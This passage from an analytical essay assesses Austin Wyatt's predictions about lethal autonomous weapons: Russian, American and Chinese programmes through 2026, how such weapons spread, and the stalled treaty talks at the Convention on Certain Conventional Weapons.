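Much of what Wyatt reports about Russian weapons also comes from state media. He cites the news agency TASS when he describes the Su-57, a crewed fighter, as a testbed for future autonomous strike aircraft. He cites Sputnik for the claim that the aircraft could decide for itself what weapons it needed. He shows some doubt by writing "allegedly", but he had little independent evidence to check such claims against.

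Wyatt's other main example is the Uran-9, a tracked robot the size of a small tank. In May 2018 a deputy defence minister confirmed that Russia had sent it to Syria, and Wyatt calls this the first time a state had admitted to deploying an autonomous ground combat vehicle in an active combat zone. He describes it as close to a supervised autonomous weapon because it could drive itself and identify and acquire targets. But a human operator had to authorise it to fire, so by his definition it was a step below that.

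The Uran-9 also performed badly in Syria. A month before the minister's announcement, A. P. Anisimov, a researcher at a Russian defence ministry institute, described the Syrian trials at a conference in St Petersburg (Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank*). The vehicle was supposed to operate several kilometres from its crew but managed only 300 to 500 metres, according to the American Foreign Policy Council. The operators lost control of it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half (The National Interest's *Russia's Uran-9 Unmanned Ground Vehicle Is in Trouble*). Task & Purpose also reported problems with targeting and delays in firing.

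These accounts all go back to Anisimov, so they amount to one source, but a good one, because a defence ministry researcher had little reason to exaggerate the faults of a Russian weapon. The thesis, completed two years later, relies instead on a report by the state broadcaster RT about the vehicle's firepower. The faults also cast doubt on the Uran-9's autonomy. A short radio range would be much less of a problem for a robot that could navigate and find targets on its own, so in practice the crews in Syria seem to have operated the vehicle by remote control over a poor connection.

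Wyatt thought Russia wanted autonomous weapons mainly to get closer to military parity with the United States and Europe. He quoted Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in this field will rule the world, and his less famous addition that it would be undesirable for anyone to win a monopoly. Together, the remarks sound as if Putin expected another country to lead and was worried about it, which supports Wyatt's interpretation, although the first remark is usually read as a bid for dominance.

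### The three countries in late 2026

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is still the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 version that Wyatt used. It does not ban such weapons, but senior officials must review those that combine a high degree of autonomy with the power to kill. The deputy secretary can waive most of the review when there is an urgent military need. In 2019 the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet needed the review, according to Breaking Defense (2023), which fits Wyatt's view that the United States had nothing to demonstrate. The Pentagon's later statements were vaguer. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report and explain any waiver within 30 days, according to AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

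In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the definition of a LAWS should expand to cover the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. That would bring in targeting software such as Maven. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan 2026) favors a more modest revision. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that some Democrats in Congress suspected the administration wanted to weaken safety rules and human control.

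The order followed a dispute directly relevant to Wyatt's third measure. In February 2026 the Pentagon clashed with the AI company Anthropic, which would not agree to the use of its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons. But the armed forces were already using Claude. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the American advocacy group ARI, cites press reports that Claude played a part in the raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and in the campaign against Iran. In the same paper, ARI asks Congress to set a minimum time for decisions about autonomous lethal attacks.

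Wyatt was right that American companies would keep resisting some military work, but their resistance has narrowed. Google left Project Maven, while Anthropic objected to particular uses and supplied the Pentagon for others.

The biggest American change since 2020 has been organisational. In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme meant to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within about two years. In July 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems, who would report directly to the top of the department (Williams (2026), in *Under new management*). In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would become the country's twelfth combatant command (Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*).

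*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set the timetable for the command. The Pentagon wants to choose a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command working at a basic level by 1 October. The armed services are to create careers in robotics. In Horowitz's theory, such changes to recruitment and structure are the hard part of adopting an innovation, so they may matter more than another billion dollars for research. But most of the plan has yet to be carried out. Congress has to authorise a new combatant command, though the memo says Hegseth can delegate existing powers if it does not. The mission statement covers producing cheap unmanned systems in large numbers but does not specify whether they will choose their own targets.

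Less is known with confidence about China. It showed new uncrewed combat aircraft at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, and its armed forces have invested in swarms for years. Kania's caution still applies here, and China has not fought a war in which others could examine the wreckage. Wyatt's refusal to assume an American lead therefore remains reasonable, but nothing has properly tested it.

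Russia has changed the most. Bondar (2026) identifies training, technology and partnership as the main drivers of its programme in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. The programme still relies on foreign computer chips, such as the American processors in the drones from Zaporizhzhia. FIIA's *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2026), a Finnish briefing paper, concludes that the war in Ukraine has made it increasingly clear that human oversight is decreasing in some weapons now in use.

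Wyatt looked for Russian progress in the Uran-9 and the Su-57, but it came from small disposable drones. Russia was almost certainly the weakest of the three powers in money, research and talent, yet the best-documented weapon that selected its own target is Russian. Wyatt's five measures are better at predicting which country can build a weapon reliable enough for a crowded battlefield than which country will first use a less reliable one.

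## What did he expect for diffusion and arms racing, and does the argument hold?

Wyatt expected lethal autonomous weapon systems to spread faster than any earlier revolution in military affairs and to help rising powers against stronger rivals. Events since 2020 support these predictions much better for simple weapons than for sophisticated ones.

### Why the first mover's lead would be short

Wyatt starts with what kept earlier innovations from spreading beyond a few states. For aircraft carriers, the barrier was mainly cost. Nuclear weapons also require specialised knowledge, and many societies abhor them. States that could not afford such weapons had to wait or depend on a great power, which gained influence by supplying them.

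LAWS avoid most of these obstacles because their components come largely from civilian industry. No small group of governments controls the supply, as one might with weapons-grade uranium, and copying finished software costs almost nothing. The first mover would therefore have the weapon to itself only briefly. Wyatt compared LAWS most closely to cyberwarfare, which spread quickly because the barriers were low, and he expected LAWS to spread in a similar way, but more slowly.

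He thought this mattered because slow diffusion had limited earlier contests between great powers. Smaller states without the new weapon had to choose a protector, so few of them acted independently. His example is Melos, a small island that tried to stay neutral between Athens and Sparta until Athens destroyed it. With cheap autonomous weapons, states in a similar position today, such as Singapore or Indonesia, might be able to resist pressure from both the United States and China. But their neighbours would then have a reason to arm, so Wyatt expected middle powers to gain independence and regional wars to become more likely. Some middle powers would be worse off, such as Australia, which has long used better technology to make up for its small armed forces. Wyatt told UNSW that the spread of autonomous weapons would threaten this advantage.

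### What a challenger gains

The argument about rivalry comes from realist theories of international relations, in which the leading state keeps its position only by being the strongest and richest, and a rising state feels constrained by the leader. The rising state does not need to build aircraft carriers, for example, if it can build autonomous boats that swarm and disable a carrier group in shallow water. The leader sees the danger and invests in the same technology.

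This is hard to reconcile with the argument about diffusion. If autonomous weapons spread quickly, the leader can copy whatever the challenger does, and the challenger's advantage soon disappears. One can repair the argument by considering what each side already owns. When Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, it made all older battleships obsolete, including Britain's own, and Britain had the most to lose. Cheap swarms that could sink carriers would likewise hurt the country with the most carriers, even if that country had swarms too. Wyatt writes of a "levelling effect", which fits this version better than the idea that the first adopter gains a lasting lead. He also concedes that early adopters often fail to benefit. The French navy pioneered the submarine and several other innovations in the late nineteenth century, yet Britain remained the strongest naval power.

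### Rivalry before any demonstration

Wyatt's first evidence that this contest had already begun was the Third Offset Strategy, which the Pentagon launched in 2014. Two earlier offsets had used new technology to counter Soviet military strength. The third was supposed to make the armed forces innovate quickly with civilian partners, especially in autonomy and cyberwarfare. Wyatt thought it also had a new motive, the Pentagon's fear that several rivals could use cheap autonomous weapons to undermine American conventional power.

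Wyatt judged that the Third Offset strategy at first impressed Chinese policymakers more than American ones. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, defeated one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Chinese officials saw this as a "sputnik-moment", a shock like the one the first Soviet satellite gave the United States in 1957. Chinese military researchers routinely translated Western work on the subject, and senior officers described a coming age of "intelligentized" warfare. China aimed to overtake the United States in this new kind of warfare without first catching up in the older kind, an approach analysts call a "leapfrog" strategy. In the United States, the Third Offset became less visible early in Donald Trump's first presidency, but in 2019 the Pentagon published an AI strategy that warned against leaving the initiative to rivals.

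The claims about AlphaGo and the Third Offset's effect in China come from a 2019 report by CNAS, a Washington research institute. Robert Work, one of its two authors, had been the strategy's main advocate as deputy defence secretary. He knew the subject as well as anyone, but he also had a motive to believe that China had taken his strategy seriously.

None of this amounts to an arms race, in which rivals build up their weapons because of each other. Wyatt's evidence consists mostly of speeches, strategies and research funding. The Third Offset began largely as a response to Chinese missiles that could keep American ships and aircraft at a distance, rather than to Chinese autonomous weapons. Kania found no direct evidence in 2020 that China had fielded an AI weapon, so "mutual attention" better describes the situation at the time. Mutual attention is still enough to support the article's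 claim about incubation.

The case for an arms race is stronger in 2026. Hiebert reports in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, an essay for the Canadian institute CIGI, that the Trump administration vowed in its 2025 National Security Strategy that America would dominate autonomous weapons. Hiebert also describes a study in which Georgetown University researchers examined thousands of Chinese military procurement requests since 2022 and found that China was prototyping AI to pilot uncrewed combat vehicles and to identify and strike targets. However, the researchers suggest that part of the motive is domestic. China's leaders increasingly distrust their officers, and Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign has removed more than half of the most senior ones. Such distrust might lead a government to automate its army even without a foreign rival.

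### How low are the barriers?

The most obvious objection to Wyatt's claim of low barriers is in his own thesis, where he writes at the end of the chapter on LAWS that only large, wealthy states are likely to have the infrastructure and resources to acquire full LAWS first and use them effectively. In *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, he also writes that civilian software is generally not robust enough for war. The designers of a self-driving car, for example, do not have to assume that someone is trying to jam or deceive it.

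Separating basic weapons from advanced ones resolves most of the contradiction. Kallenborn said in Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* (2024) that the term "autonomous weapon" covers "an incredibly broad scale of different things". Heat-seeking missiles, which have followed their targets unaided since the 1950s, are near the basic end of that scale.

*Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk*, a 2024 paper from the British defence institute RUSI, more usefully divides LAWS into three tiers. A "minimum viable product" is the simplest version that works, "military off the shelf" systems are those that armed forces can buy ready-made, and "boutique" systems are the most specialised. The paper treats the spread of LAWS as inevitable but assesses its likelihood and impact separately for each tier, because the tiers differ greatly in sophistication, the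 risks they pose and what they demand of the user.

A small drone with a commercial computer that dives at anything resembling a truck would belong in the lowest tier, while a stealthy aircraft that fights its way through air defences on its own would belong in the highest. Wyatt's low barriers fit the drone, and his remark about large, wealthy states fits the aircraft. His introduction draws a similar distinction, saying that less autonomous weapons have much lower technical requirements. But he needs the same weapons to be both easy to acquire and able to change the balance between the United States and China. The weapons that almost anyone can acquire would not obviously do that, unless sheer numbers make up for their simplicity.

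In 2025, Strategic Studies Quarterly published *The Disruptive Impact of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Diffusion*, a review by US Air Force officer Joshua Goldfarb of the book Wyatt made from the thesis. Goldfarb accepts that autonomy itself may be inexpensive, but argues that a country that wants to influence events across Southeast Asia still needs costly platforms to carry it, such as long-range aircraft or ships. Adding autonomy to a gun that defends a single site is much cheaper, but its effect is local.

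The political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018) that advanced weapons have become so complex that copying them no longer saves even a rich state much time or money. Imperial Germany could build a battleship comparable to the *Dreadnought*, but China struggled to bring its fighter jets up to American standards despite having far better access to foreign technology. An article in War on the Rocks applies the argument to advanced drones. Much of the relevant knowledge is tacit, meaning that engineers acquire it through practice, and the article quotes Ashton Carter, a former American defence secretary, and his co-authors as writing that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen".

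This argument works well for jet engines and stealth aircraft but less well for software. Whoever captures an unencrypted computer, as the Ukrainians did in Zaporizhzhia, may have a working copy of the program, although not the data and experience that went into it. The physical bottleneck is the processor, but Western export controls have not kept American chips out of Russian drones. The barriers to the lowest tier are therefore about as low as Wyatt said.

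### Unable or unwilling?

In a 2014 article, Gilli and Gilli criticised the statistics behind adoption-capacity theory, on which Wyatt's framework depends. Horowitz had tested the theory on 233 terrorist groups to see which adopted suicide bombing. He used a group's age as a sign of how rigid it was, and found that older groups were less likely to adopt the tactic. Gilli and Gilli made three objections to this test, and they summarise and defend their article in *Authors' Response*.

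The Gillis argued first that size would measure rigidity better than age, since management research emphasises the difficulties of large organisations. Second, Horowitz calculated age by subtracting a group's founding year from 2006. A group that formed in 1983 and lasted one year therefore counted as 23 years old, though it never had time to become rigid. Third, they objected that he treated every group that did not adopt suicide bombing as unable to, when some may not have wanted to. They expected groups to want it more when facing a well-armoured enemy. Once they allowed for this, Horowitz's key variable was not statistically significant in seven of their nine models.

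Horowitz replied that they had misunderstood the theory, which was about whether a group had formed before or after suicide bombing began, which he dated to 1981. He also ran new tests, and pointed out that suicide bombers mostly attack fixed targets such as police stations, so the number of armoured vehicles an enemy has is a poor guide to a group's incentive to use suicide bombing. The Gillis answered that armies also use such vehicles to guard fixed targets, but admitted the measure was imperfect.

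The Gillis have the stronger argument on the main point. Of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing, 18 formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Young groups may have adopted the tactic because they were flexible, or because they formed when it was prominent, and Horowitz's tests cannot separate the two explanations. But this does not refute the theory as Wyatt uses it, since even the Gillis accept that organisational difficulties slow the spread of drone warfare.

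Wyatt kept one of the doubtful measures, organisational age, and uses it to assess the armed forces of Indonesia and Singapore. The objection about motives applies less to him because he added foreign threats and public attitudes to Horowitz's framework. Events have since shown how much motives matter. Singapore is far richer than Ukraine and has a sophisticated arms industry, but it is Ukraine that has reportedly tested weapons that choose their own targets, because it is fighting a larger enemy that jams its drones.

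### Spread beyond the great powers

Ukraine also counts against Wyatt's expectation that large, wealthy states would come first, at least for simple weapons. Elsewhere, there is more evidence that countries can make or buy autonomous targeting than that they have used it. Sweden's test drone and South Korea's Super aEgis II are examples of this capability.

Proof of use is harder to get, as with the Kargu-2 in Libya. The National Interest's *Is It Too Late to Stop the Spread of Autonomous Weapons?* gives two more examples from earlier in the war in Ukraine, the Russian loitering munitions KUB-BLA and Lancet 3. Some analysts doubted that the KUB-BLA could find targets by itself. The reports that Russia had used the Lancet 3 came from the state conglomerate that owns its manufacturer.

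Purchases of autonomous weapons are rising in Southeast Asia, the region Wyatt studied most closely, according to *Closing the Capability Gap*, a University of Oxford summary of an article by Jai Galliott. But the summary also refers to drones and unmanned systems in general, so it is weak evidence about weapons that select their own targets.

The well-documented cases so far all involve states, so Wyatt's prediction about armed groups remains unproven. Armed groups could probably get the technology, since the simplest version needs little more than a drone, a small computer and image-recognition software, but many may have little use for it. Autonomy is most valuable against an enemy that can jam radio links or hunt down pilots, and a remotely controlled drone is good enough against a police post that can do neither.

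Lethal autonomous weapons have spread more slowly than the comparison with cyberwarfare suggested. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported activists as saying that armed forces had used drones that strike independently in some instances, but had not rolled them out widely (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)).

### A treaty or common standards?

Wyatt sees serious practical, political and technical obstacles to an effective ban on LAWS. Without a ban, he told UNSW, governments should develop common technical and doctrinal standards, which would make early users less likely to attack by mistake or escalate a crisis. His thesis proposes starting with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). ASEAN's defence ministers have already adopted guidelines for encounters between military aircraft and between ships, and Wyatt uses these as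 a model for a non-binding regional framework.

Such guidelines have the advantage that they can cover behaviour other countries can see, such as how close an uncrewed boat comes to a foreign ship, whereas a ban on machines that decide to fire would depend on knowing what happened inside the machine. But progress has been slow. In 2025 ASEAN's defence ministers issued a statement on AI, and its foreign ministers expressed concern about the effect of autonomous weapons on stability, but the Lowy Institute was still urging the region to agree on limits.

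Voluntary norms have also lost support among the great powers. More than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" at a 2024 summit on responsible military AI in Seoul. Hiebert reports that at the next summit, in Spain, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the follow-up agreement, and that the United States, China, Russia and Israel did not. This weakens the practical case for preferring voluntary rules to a treaty, since the countries that reject binding rules are now rejecting voluntary ones too.

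Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues (2023) argue for legal norms because, until those exist, armed forces are setting the standard through what they do, including their use of loitering munitions that may already qualify as autonomous. Many governments also support binding rules. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 of them in November 2026, when the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva for a review conference (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

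The convention has 128 members and works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiations on binding rules. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was cut back on the last night. At about two in the morning, it still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and his account of the closed meeting relies partly on what delegates told him. But ABC News confirms that the members will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a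 machine accountable’*, also attributes the failure to start formal negotiations to Russia.

Wyatt was therefore right about the political obstacles, which have grown since. In 2020 he wrote that Russia opposed a ban but was not actively blocking discussion, whereas this time it held up even the conference's agenda.

Løvold concludes that governments serious about a treaty must now pursue one outside the convention. Governments negotiated the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines that way, and the United States, Russia and China never joined it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not bind the countries now testing them, but it could bind many of the middle powers that Wyatt expected to adopt the weapons next. A government that felt as threatened as Ukraine's would still have strong reasons to stay out.
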